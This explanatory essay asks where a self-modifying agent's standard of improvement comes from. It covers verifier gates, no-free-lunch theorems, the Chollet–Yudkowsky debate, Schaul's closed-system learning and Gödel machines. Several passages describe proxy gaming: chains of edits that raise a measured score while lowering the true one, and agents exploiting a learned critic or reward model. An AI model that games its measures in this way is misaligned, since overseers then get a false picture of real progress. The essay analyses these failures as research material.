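# Where a self-modifying agent's standard of "better" comes from, and whether it needs outside competition

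## Self-modification, self-improvement and the meaning of "better"

A self-modifying agent is a computer program, or a larger system built around one, that can change the way it works. It might improve itself, use its new abilities to improve itself again, and so on for a long time. To do this, it needs a standard for telling improvements from other changes. Researchers disagree about whether this standard can come from the agent itself or must come from its surroundings, perhaps from competitors.

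Suppose a program that sorts customer records has written two edits to its own code and can install either one. Edit A halves the running time on long lists but doubles the memory the program needs. Edit B makes the program slightly slower but small enough to run on a cheap handheld device. Which edit is better depends on what the program is for, so reading the edits more closely will not settle the choice.

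### The terms

Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own program, weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network) or procedures, whether or not the change is an improvement. For current AI agents, the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also counts changes to prompts, memory, tools and the logic that connects them. Plenty of self-modification isn't aimed at improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection but keep the same underlying algorithm.

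Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the agent better by a stated standard, and a standard is any way of ranking versions of the agent. An edit that makes the agent faster but uses more memory improves it if versions are ranked by speed and makes it worse if they are ranked by memory use. Yampolskiy notes that the problem is worse for general-purpose software, where a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, making it hard to claim that the new version is better overall.

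Often nobody can measure the standard directly. The owner of the sorting program wants it to run fast on every list that customers will ever send, but can time it on only a few hundred test lists. Speed on those test lists is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the standard. A verifier is a procedure that checks a candidate answer or change, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or a second model that acts as judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "verifier" more narrowly, for checkers with a guarantee against false approvals, and calls fallible checkers judges.

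Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) formalize the choice between edits in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. Let *p* be the current program and *q* a candidate replacement. A gate *V*(*p*, *q*) always halts and returns 1 (install *q*) or 0 (keep *p*). Each program also has a true score *J*, which may be impossible to compute, and *q* is a strict improvement when *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*). A gate is sound if it approves only strict improvements, and complete if it approves all of them.

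For programs in general, no gate can approve every real improvement and reject every other candidate. The proof starts from a program *p* with a true score of 0 and constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. The candidate is contrived, and the theorem doesn't rule out useful gates, such as one that approves only real improvements but misses many of them. Moser and colleagues also show that both guarantees hold if the gate runs each candidate for a limited time and considers a limited number of them, though only relative to the score that such limited runs can measure.

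Their result about repeated updates matters more for ordinary practice. They construct a chain of edits in which every step raises the limited score and lowers the true one. The sorting program could do this if no test list had more than a thousand records and each edit sped up short lists but slightly slowed long ones. After ten approved edits, the test times would look excellent, but a customer with a million records would wait longer than before the first edit.

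External feedback is information about success that the agent's own current beliefs or outputs do not determine. For example, timing an edited program on a real machine provides external feedback, but the program's own prediction that it will be faster does not. A closed system consists of an agent and its surroundings and receives no outside input after the start. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) describes an observer outside such a system who assesses the agent but cannot pass the assessment in. The agent therefore has to learn from proxies inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic. Without any feedback, the process is, in Schaul's words, "merely one of self-modification".

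Schaul's worked example is an agent that writes mathematics. It shares a closed system with a proof checker and earns one point for each new proof the checker accepts, while the observer cares only whether the system has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (unproved when Schaul wrote). The checker is inside the closed system, but its verdicts do not depend on what the agent believes. So a closed system can contain feedback that is external to the agent's opinions. Much of the disagreement about self-improvement comes from confusing what is outside the agent's opinions with what is outside the system.

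### Setting, applying and correcting a standard

Judging what is "better" also involves three separate tasks: setting the standard (deciding what counts), applying it (measuring a candidate against it), and correcting it (finding out that the standard itself is wrong). An agent might be able to do any one of these without the others.

The standard for a sorting program can be set in one sentence: the output must hold the same records as the input, in order. Applying it takes little computation. A verifier makes *n* − 1 comparisons between neighbours to check the order of *n* records, then compares the contents with the input. The standard needs correcting only if someone wrote it carelessly. If it required only order, an edit that made the program always return an empty list would pass every test and run faster than any real sorting routine. Running more tests against the same standard would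 not expose the fault, but a person who wanted the records back would notice it at once.

In chess the rules set the standard, and anyone can apply it to a finished game. Applying it to two versions of a chess program is harder because luck affects each result. Ignoring draws, the standard error of a win rate over *n* games is about 0.5/√*n*, so it takes roughly 2,500 games for a 52% win rate to be two standard errors above even. To save time, a program may rank positions by a proxy, such as the value of the pieces left on the board. That proxy leads it to reject winning sacrifices, and its losses will eventually reveal the error. Game results can correct the proxy because winning is the standard, but they cannot show whether winning is the right standard. If the owner wanted a practice partner for children, a version that crushes every beginner in fifteen moves would be a worse program,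 however many games it won.

Weather forecasting is harder at every stage, and even setting the standard is contentious. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement, how well it matches the weather, and how much it benefits people who act on it. These standards can conflict. For example, a forecaster who exaggerates the risk of a storm so that people take shelter departs from their own judgement to benefit the public. Checking whether a forecast matches the weather requires waiting for observations, because nothing inside the forecaster can replace them.

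As for correction, there is a well-documented case from 1884, which Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs. That spring Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts, usually twice a day. Of 2,803 forecasts, 100 predicted a tornado, and 28 of those came true. Another 23 tornadoes arrived where Finley had predicted none, and the remaining 2,680 forecasts of "no tornado" were right. Finley scored the forecasts by the share that were correct:

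(28 + 2,680) / 2,803 = 96.6%.

Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado", without looking at a weather map, would have been right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2% of the time. A self-modifying forecaster programmed to accept any edit that raised its percentage correct would have adopted this rule. It would have recorded the change as an improvement, even though it no longer predicted any tornadoes.

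Better measures followed within months. Gilbert's subtracts the hits that a random forecaster would get by chance. The logician C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had predicted and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley had raised a false alarm:

28/51 − 72/2,752 ≈ 0.52.

Gilbert's measure and one by the mathematician M. H. Doolittle both give a score of zero to a forecaster who always says "no tornado". But Finley's forecasts score 0.22 on Gilbert's measure and 0.14 on Doolittle's. It was much easier to show that the old standard was wrong than to settle on a new one.

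None of this required new tornadoes, because Gilbert worked from Finley's published figures. He proposed that the score should instead measure skill, with more credit for predicting a rare event than a common one.

Schaul doubts that an agent in a closed system could do the same for its own standard, because a learner can use feedback to correct its behaviour, but that process does not correct the feedback. Chen and colleagues describe a related failure called frame lock-in, in which a system has honest, well-grounded measurements but still pursues an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. They argue that detecting this requires a vantage point outside the system's own criteria. The Finley affair fits their claim, and it also suggests that the vantage point may not need to contain very much, since Gilbert used only arithmetic and a different view of what forecasts are for.

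### From the intelligence explosion to the bootstrap fallacy

Early writing on self-improving machines mostly ignored these distinctions. The most famous argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). As Yampolskiy quotes it, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would use. His argument is about ability, and he takes for granted that something can tell which new designs are better.

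Programs that learned to improve themselves tended to make some early progress and then stop. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed and is then run on its own code. The first pass might gain 20%, the second 3%, and after a few more the gain is zero. By the 2000s, the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit was dismissively called the "bootstrap fallacy".

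Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examined whether it is a fallacy to think a program can improve itself without limit. He asked whether there is a level of capability, which he called universality, at which a program can do so. He separated this from two easier questions, whether a machine as intelligent as a human could build another of equal intelligence and whether a faster computer could do the same thinking sooner. Neither ability would imply that a machine could keep improving forever.

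Hall argues against universality first from the history of AI. For half a century, AI systems that learned from experience could not learn outside an area their designers had chosen, and systems with broader scope "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Douglas Lenat's discovery program Eurisko and its predecessor AM came closest to overcoming this limit, but they also stalled. Animal learning is limited too. Chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and humans settle into a fairly fixed understanding as adults. Hall's more theoretical argument is that every learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions for generalizing from examples it has seen to new cases. Strong assumptions make learning fast but narrow and tend to trap the learner at a solution that is better only than similar ones, while weak assumptions make learning too slow for sizeable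 problems.

Hall also gave several suggestive arguments for the other side, and one that he found compelling. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, can find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall saw no barrier to ever closer approximations. Living cells reproduce themselves although no engineered factory does, so something engineers have never achieved may still be possible. Evolution searches for new structures much as Lenat's programs did, and by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Humans achieve far more than chimpanzees despite the small genetic difference between them, and Hall thought a general learning ability was the most likely explanation.

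The compelling argument for universality was based on the scientific community. Individual scientists have poor memories, grow set in their ways and die, but science as a whole continues, occasionally replaces its basic assumptions, and has no obvious upper bound on what it can learn. Hall also used this to answer the argument from inductive bias, since one person may be stuck with the wrong assumptions, while a community can try many and eventually find some that fit a part of reality. He concluded that universality is possible and that science is an example of it. He also inferred that runaway self-improvement would take a community of machines at the level of research scientists, and would therefore come more slowly than many people feared.

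A few centuries of science cannot really support the step from "no obvious upper bound" to "no bound". Hall has a stronger argument against the pessimists, whose first two arguments generalise from systems that may simply have been too weak. But his best examples all rely on outside evidence. Scientists run experiments whose results they do not control, and Solomonoff's method predicts a string that something else provides. Hall's case that learners in contact with the world may have no ceiling leaves open what an agent could do in a closed system, including which of the three jobs it could do there.

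Hall also expected early human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but the opposite happened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work in the company's research organisation. Both companies say that people still choose which problems to work on and which results to pursue.

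## The objection, premise by premise

Written out as an argument, the case against self-improvement from within has five steps:

1. A change to an agent is an improvement only relative to a standard.
2. The agent must apply that standard with knowledge it already has.
3. That knowledge cannot reveal its own errors.
4. So correction must come from outside.
5. Only competition supplies correction without limit.

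If all of this is right, an agent without competitors will eventually stop improving, or will keep making changes that only it would judge to be improvements. Critics of self-improving AI tend to accept only parts of the argument, and some parts are much stronger than others.

Hardly anyone disputes that improvement is relative to a standard, and it is hard to deny that an agent must judge with the knowledge it has when it decides. Der Spiegel (2026) describes the practical worry that if an AI cannot tell whether what it has built is good or bad, the loop may halt after one round. But an agent can learn more between decisions. A program that doesn't know which of two edits is faster can time them both and find out. The objection therefore needs the stronger claim that no test or calculation the agent could carry out would give it the knowledge it lacks.

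The first seriously disputed premise, that knowledge cannot reveal its own errors, is false if taken literally. Suppose an agent believes that its sorting routine never loses a record, but its logs show that the routine once returned 999 records when given 1,000. The agent can tell from the contradiction that something is wrong, though not whether the fault is in the routine or the logs. It could not detect mistaken beliefs this way if they were consistent with each other. So the premise is plausible only for some errors, and only those would need correction from outside.

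"Outside" is also ambiguous, because it can mean outside the agent's opinions or outside the whole system. Most people who believe in self-improvement can agree that correction comes from outside in the first sense. The stronger conclusion, that new information must keep entering the system, doesn't follow from the earlier steps. The claim about competition needs separate evidence, because experiments, measurements and proofs also correct mistakes without a rival.

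### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results, bear on the claim that improvement is relative to a standard. The best known are by David Wolpert, the first of which he published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a case small enough to check by hand. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings, and each bowl is either tasty (T) or not (N). Before each bowl, a learner predicts which it will be, knowing only how the earlier ones turned out. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, one for each function that assigns T or N to three points.

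Suppose a self-modifying agent can install either of two prediction rules, "Repeat" or "Switch". Both guess T on the first morning. After that, "Repeat" guesses whatever happened the day before, and "Switch" guesses the opposite.

| History | Errors by Repeat | Errors by Switch |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
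| NNN | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Each rule gets 12 of the 24 predictions wrong, as does any other of the 128 possible rules. This is because whatever a rule predicts on a given morning, it is wrong in half of the histories that fit the mornings so far. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that every rule also has the same spread of errors, with no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last.

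Replacing Switch with Repeat is therefore an improvement in some worlds and a setback in others. Across the two worlds where breakfasts stay the same (TTT and NNN), Repeat makes one error in six predictions and Switch makes five. Across the two where they alternate (TNT and NTN), the figures are reversed. No learner is better across all possible worlds, so calling one better assumes that some worlds matter more or are more likely. It also assumes a way of scoring, which in this example was to count every error equally.

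Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, separates the contribution of the algorithm from that of the world. For the oatmeal case, his formula comes to

expected errors = Σ *P*(*f*) × *E*(*f*),

where the sum runs over the eight histories *f*, *P*(*f*) is the probability of each history, and *E*(*f*) is the number of errors the rule makes in it. If all eight are equally likely, every rule expects 1.5 errors. If TTT and NNN each have probability 0.2 and the other six have 0.1, Repeat expects 1.3 errors and Switch 1.7. Moving the extra probability to TNT and NTN swaps those two numbers. This is why Wolpert warns that it isn't enough to show that the real world is not uniformly random. That alone doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use.

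The usual reply is that the actual world is not a random draw from all possible ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that under a uniform distribution, a thousand years of blue skies would leave tomorrow's sky as likely to be green as blue. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) explains that a uniform distribution puts most of its weight on functions that are random or nearly so, because the vast majority of possible functions are. Treating all worlds as equally likely therefore amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that if the theorems made general intelligence futile, they would contradict experience.

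Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that Wolpert argued in the 1990s that the uniform distribution has a preferred status. In a 2020 paper, he described it only as a tool for comparing algorithms and proving results about other distributions. Lattimore and Hutter prefer a distribution that favours patterns a short computer program could generate. Wolpert answers arguments of that kind by saying that they simply assume a different distribution. He is right, but an agent can benefit from a true assumption that it cannot prove. If the world contains simple patterns, an agent built to expect them will learn faster than one that isn't.

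Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorems still support a more modest claim, that for every rule for turning data into predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. They also report a result by Gordon Belot that complicates the idea that every gain brings a loss elsewhere. In some problems of predicting endless sequences, every learner has a superior that succeeds wherever it does and in other situations as well, so no learner is best. An agent facing such a problem could in principle keep improving without trade-offs, although it may not be able to find or recognise the better learners.

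None of this favours outside feedback over the agent's own judgement. Wolpert's example is cross-validation, a common method that tests candidate algorithms on data held back from training and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Averaged over all possible worlds, it does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one with the most errors. Two universes could give identical results in every experiment so far and still differ in the next one. So an agent that tests each edit against reality, or against rivals, still has to assume that the future will resemble its tests. Wolpert does mention that free lunches exist in co-evolution, where candidates develop in response to one another. This gives some algorithms an advantage over others in that setting, but it doesn't show that only competition can drive improvement.

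### Slow feedback

The more practical arguments for outside correction start from what agents need in order to learn. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), by the blogger Alexander Kruel, is an early example. Kruel accepts that an agent with unlimited computing power might in principle acquire all sorts of abilities by reasoning alone. But he argues that a real agent has to be efficient, so it must rely on slow feedback from its environment and make decisions under uncertainty. He imagines an emulated human mind that wants to become a pick-up artist using only an internet connection, and that has to wait for people to respond however fast it thinks.

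Kruel also doubts that greater intelligence brings discoveries closer together. He compares intelligence to a searchlight used to find things nobody knows to look for. An intelligence explosion would require the beam's reach to grow faster than the distance to the next discovery, and he sees no reason to expect that. Intelligence has advantages over evolution, such as planning ahead and running experiments, but he thinks intelligence and evolution both depend on luck to find anything truly new. If further gains in intelligence require a lot of resources, a rational agent might do better to pursue its goals with the intelligence it has, or to get better sensors.

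One reader replied that innovations are more common where there are more scientists, with more time and closer contact with one another. That is good evidence that innovation isn't pure luck, but it doesn't show how quickly the returns diminish. Kruel also asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. Programs have since done so.

Kruel holds that an agent with complex goals needs a complex design specification to measure whether its self-improvement has succeeded. Computing digits of pi is a simple goal, but making paperclips is much more complicated, partly because the designers would have to set limits on time, space and energy. Kruel used this to argue that a catastrophe is less likely than people feared, because designers capable of building such a machine would probably remember to include limits. But his point also implies that the first standard comes from the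 designers, so even an agent that improves in isolation starts with a standard from outside.

His case is mostly about the speed of feedback, which depends on the task. A program can time a new sorting routine in seconds, while a new drug may need years of trials. His argument doesn't require the feedback to come from competitors.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, went further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He denied that an agent could increase its intelligence much by working on its own brain. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the essay at length and answers it passage by passage.

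As Yudkowsky quotes him, Chollet argues that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, so nobody could make a "brain in jar" arbitrarily intelligent without regard to its situation. Yudkowsky answers that he knows of no major writer on the subject who disagrees, but that some minds cope with far more situations than others. For example, people can work on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because the Moon is enough like the Earth for past experience to guide them.

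Chollet also cites the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replies with Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. A predictor that assigns every sequence equal probability would still give 50% after a thousand heads. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, a predictor with 0.73 built in does best from the first flip, but Laplace's rule gets close within a dozen flips and very close after a couple of hundred. Laplace's rule would also work for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, where the predictor with 0.73 built in would fail. A human can notice that heads and tails are alternating, but Laplace's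 rule can't detect this. Solomonoff induction, the idealised method that Hall relied on, would find any pattern that a short enough program could produce.

Each of these predictors handles a wider range of orderly worlds than the one before, and Yudkowsky thinks it perverse not to call that an increase in generality. This convincingly answers Chollet's use of the theorem. The ranking still depends on caring about orderly worlds, so the answer doesn't refute the claim that improvement is relative to a standard, but people and machines do live in an orderly world.

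Chollet next argues that every known intelligence is specialised. He says that a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not even learn to control it, and that children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks whether the brain could control the octopus's body is an open empirical question with little bearing on the matter, since people given suitable controls learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. As for the children, he points out that there was no selection pressure to build into the brain what a child's surroundings reliably supplied. So the human brain's need for culture doesn't show that an engineered mind would need it, or how much information the culture contributes.

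Chollet concludes that intelligence can grow only through the "co-evolution" of a mind, its senses and its environment. This is the closest he comes to claiming that correction must come from outside. Yudkowsky accepts part of it, agreeing that any learner needs some experience to get from general assumptions to a specific problem. But he rejects the step from "some" to "a large amount", or to "so much that progress must be slow". Their main disagreement is therefore about how much experience a learner needs, which Chollet's examples don't measure.

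The rest of the exchange is about how large the gains could be. Chollet observes that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all very similar, and that the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee wouldn't have shown that humans could never reach the Moon. Chollet says that only a whole civilisation can create superhuman AI, and that such an AI, like a single person, couldn't design something greater than itself. Yudkowsky asks why a larger and faster mind, perhaps specialised in programming, couldn't outdo many people working together. He cites Garry Kasparov, who beat thousands of players at chess while they coordinated their moves online.

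Chollet also argues that bottlenecks keep self-improving systems from growing exponentially, and that science has made only linear progress despite rapidly growing resources. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science, but blames bureaucracies for the slow progress and doubts that a single unified agent would have the same problem. Boaz Barak (2017), a computer scientist who agrees with parts of Chollet's essay, thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because science keeps producing better tools for doing science.

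Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about what is possible, since none of Chollet's observations sets a firm limit. But Yudkowsky's examples are not closed systems. The world economy depends on trade, experiments and a good deal of competition. He also remarks that human civilisation taught itself by a kind of self-play, since it didn't learn from aliens. Civilisation had no outside teachers, but it always got feedback from nature, such as when a bridge or a medicine didn't work. AI companies today partly fit both views. Agents do much of the work, as Yudkowsky would expect, but people direct the organisations they work in, which is closer to Chollet's picture.

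### Ceilings, and Schaul's three conditions

Recent research on agents that edit their own code better supports the later steps of the objection. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Who evaluates the evaluator*, observe that such systems tend to improve for a while and then level off. The point at which they level off generally depends on how good the system is and how well its makers measure improvement. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), measurement matters because an agent's progress slows or stalls once it has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish.

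Suppose an agent is tested on a suite of 200 tests and keeps an edit only if the new version passes more of them than the old one. It can accept at most 200 edits, because its score can't rise more than 200 times. Once it passes every test, a brilliant edit scores no higher than a useless one.

But this ceiling exists because the test suite has a top score. A proof checker is just as fixed, yet there are always more theorems for it to check. Even when an agent has reached the top score on a test suite, somebody can write harder tests without being the agent's rival. So the plateaus are evidence that an agent needs feedback that keeps distinguishing better versions from worse ones, and competition is one possible source of that feedback.

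Schaul accepts much of the objection, including that learning gets its direction from feedback and that feedback cannot correct itself. He still concludes that an agent in a closed system can improve far beyond its starting data if it meets three conditions.

The first is aligned feedback. The agent's internal score must agree with what the outside observer cares about, and keep agreeing as the agent changes. The feedback must also be informative enough to learn from, without too much noise or delay. Schaul thinks the most common failure is a badly designed critic or reward function that becomes exploitable over time. Nobody can step into a closed system to repair it, so its designer has to get the feedback right in advance.

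The agent also needs coverage, which is experience broad enough to include everything the observer cares about. This is a separate requirement because a self-improving agent influences the data it learns from and may stop exploring. Timing would show that a new sorting method is much faster than the present one, but an agent that only makes small adjustments to its present method will never try the new one.

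The last condition is scale, meaning enough computing power and memory. Schaul expects computing power to keep growing, so he treats this as a practical matter and sets it aside.

He is most interested in agents that learn through language alone, which he calls Socratic learning. He asks readers to imagine a circle of philosophers deliberating undisturbed for thousands of years, without collecting any new observations, and what they might have worked out by now. When he wrote, no method of training language models gave good enough feedback for this. Predicting the next word ties a model to real text, but doesn't match what people want from it and can't take it beyond the training data. Human preferences match what people want by definition, but asking for them brings in outside input, so the system is no longer closed. A model trained to imitate those preferences keeps the system closed,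 but the agent can learn to exploit that model.

Schaul proposes replacing the single all-purpose critic with many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and score. A further critic decides which games the agent should play. That critic must also share the observer's standard, so the problem of alignment remains. But the critic's job is easier, because it can judge whether a game helped overall after the agent has played it for a while, rather than assess every sentence.

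Schaul's paper is a position paper, and its conclusion depends heavily on its conditions. One condition is feedback that stays aligned for as long as the agent keeps changing, which is most of what the objection says a closed system cannot have. Schaul does show that a lack of new information is not in itself a barrier, because the necessary outside contribution could all come at the start, in the design of the feedback. Whether anyone could design that feedback well enough in advance is a harder question, and Schaul would not rely on doing so in practice. He writes that people building artificial superintelligence will almost surely want to keep checking that it remains aligned.

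## A standard built in at the start

The simplest way to give an agent a standard is for the designer to state once, before the agent starts running, what counts as success. The agent then ranks every later version of itself by that statement, without needing a rival. It could use the standard to find improvements that the designer never thought of, even though critics object that such a standard only passes on what the designer already knew.

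The standard is usually a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. The designer of the sorting program might use the number of lists the program sorts before its computer shuts down.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents the most fully worked-out design of this kind. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine.

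At the start, the machine's memory holds an ordinary program that does its job, though not necessarily well, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms, statements it accepts without proof. Some describe the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory and what resources it uses. Others describe the machine's initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function. The rest are standard rules of arithmetic and probability. The code can include a description of itself without circularity, because a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program.

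The searcher looks for two things at once, a "switch program" that would carry out a rewrite and a proof that running it is a good idea. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observation, so it can't slip in a false step. Before the machine runs a switch program, it must prove that

*U*(switch now) > *U*(keep searching),

where *U* is expected utility. In Schmidhuber's main example, this is the expected sum of all rewards from the present step to the end of the machine's life.

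Suppose the sorting program has 1,000,000 steps left, needs 100 steps to sort a list and earns one point per list. If it keeps its present code, it will sort 10,000 lists. The searcher then finds a rewrite that takes 100,000 steps to install and cuts the cost of each list to 80 steps. Assume for now that further searching would find nothing else. Switching would yield

(1,000,000 − 100,000) / 80 = 11,250 lists,

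so the machine switches. If the installation took 300,000 steps, the machine would sort only 700,000 / 80 = 8,750 lists, and it would keep its old code. The two options are equal at an installation cost of 200,000 steps. The machine doesn't need to calculate either total exactly, because it only has to prove which is larger.

The value of "keep searching" includes anything the searcher would find later. Suppose another 50,000 steps of searching, with no lists sorted in the meantime, would reveal a way to install the same improvement in 20,000 steps. Waiting would then yield 930,000 / 80 = 11,625 sorted lists. The first rewrite still beats the old code, but switching to it now no longer beats waiting, so the machine can't prove that it should switch.

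This comparison is the basis of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes is better than waiting for any alternative that its searcher would have produced. The value of switching also depends on how the new code will handle later rewrites, so one proof covers the whole series. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck at a solution that is better only than similar ones, which was Hall's worry about learners with strong assumptions. But the switch is best only relative to the given utility function, axioms and proof searcher. If the designer gave the machine the careless sorting standard that accepts empty lists, the machine could prove that it should return only empty lists.

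### What the axioms leave open

In the example so far, the saving followed from the code alone. Now suppose the rewrite uses a method that needs only 60 steps for a list that arrives nearly in order, but 120 steps for any other list. If a share *q* of future lists are nearly in order, the average cost is 120 − 60*q* steps. With an installation cost of 100,000 steps, the machine would sort

900,000 / (120 − 60*q*) lists.

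That comes to 12,500 lists when *q* is 0.8, so switching is right, but only about 8,333 when *q* is 0.2, so switching is a mistake. The options are equal when exactly half the lists are nearly in order. If the axioms allow any value of *q* and don't make some values more likely than others, the machine can't prove that switching is better, because switching would be worse in some of the worlds they allow. A faster computer wouldn't help, since the proof doesn't exist.

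The designer could add an assumption about how likely each value of *q* is. If all values are equally likely, the expected yield is about 10,397 lists, and the machine switches. If low values are more likely, with a probability density of 2(1 − *q*), the expected yield is about 9,206, and the machine keeps its old code. The two machines have the same utility function, and neither has seen any lists. They reach different results about which rewrite is an improvement because their designers weighted the possible worlds differently, as one would expect from Wolpert's formula.

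The machine can also use evidence. One of its instructions reads part of the memory, which can include inputs from the environment, and records the contents as a theorem with a time attached. Suppose 80 of the last 100 lists were nearly in order. To apply this to future lists, the machine needs an axiom, such as that all the lists come from the same source and don't affect one another. If it also starts by treating every value of *q* as equally likely, Laplace's rule gives the next list an 81/102 chance of being nearly in order. The expected yield is then about 12,450 lists, and the machine can prove that it should switch. According to Schmidhuber, it could also rewrite itself to run experiments if it could prove that the information would be worth the effort of getting it.

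The Gödel machine has no competitors, so it is a good counterexample to the claim that an agent needs them. It is a much weaker counterexample to the claim that an agent needs evidence, because Schmidhuber designed it to receive inputs and rewards from an environment, and without them it can find only improvements that follow from its axioms.

Those improvements can still be substantial. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a forum post, answers an argument that they are impossible. In that argument, a program's complexity is the length of the shortest program that behaves the same way. The premise is that a better predictor must be more complex, and the conclusion is that no program could write a better predictor than itself. The post replies that a bad predictor can be more complex than a good one, because describing all its mistakes takes a lot of information.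 The measure also ignores running time, so a program could make itself a thousand times faster without becoming more complex. One commenter offers the Gödel machine as a counterexample to the original argument. This counterexample works for gains like the first rewrite of the sorting program, where calculation was enough.

### Useful changes without proofs

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine would therefore have to ignore some useful rewrites, even with unlimited computing power, because it could not prove that they are useful.

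Moser and colleagues show that a gate that requires proofs will miss infinitely many real improvements. In their simplest case, a program succeeds if it eventually outputs 1, and a candidate is an improvement if it succeeds where the present program fails. But one way to fail is to run forever, and no general method can confirm that a program will do so. So no computer could list all the real improvements. A computer could, however, list every candidate that a fixed proof checker would approve, by working through all possible proofs. If the checker missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to this list would complete it, which is impossible, so the checker must miss infinitely many.

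Schmidhuber anticipated objections of this kind and replied that a real machine has a limited life and faces a limited number of events, so it may never encounter the infinite cases that such theorems concern. This is a fair reply, but the time his proof searcher takes is a more practical difficulty.

The searcher tests short programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the computing time equal to its assumed probability. If there are 10 possible instructions, a proof-generating program 30 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. If that program needs a million steps to produce the proof, the search would take on the order of 10³⁶ steps, or about 30 billion years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because this factor of 10³⁰ doesn't grow as the problems become harder. The machine could reduce the factor by rewriting its searcher,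 but only after the original searcher had found a proof that it should.

The bigger problem is that the benefits of most changes to modern AI systems depend on facts like *q*. Nobody can prove from a neural network's weights that another week of training will make it more useful to its customers. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that working systems have replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical estimates and outside benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, tests its rewrites instead of proving that they are useful.

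Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, try to keep some of the original rigour. Their system accepts a change only if the evidence is strong enough to keep the risk of error over the whole series of changes within a set limit. The limit covers the whole series because mistakes accumulate. If each test wrongly approves a useless change 5% of the time, an agent that tests 100 useless changes will install about five of them. Lowering the rate to 0.05% per test would keep the chance of even one false approval to at most 5%, but the agent would need more data and would reject more real improvements.

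Statistical tests don't remove the general limit. Moser and colleagues prove that even a gate that makes random errors can't keep its error rate at or below one third on every possible candidate. Wu and colleagues avoid this result by certifying improvement only on a specified evaluation. Their guarantee therefore depends on whether that evaluation measures what the designer cares about.

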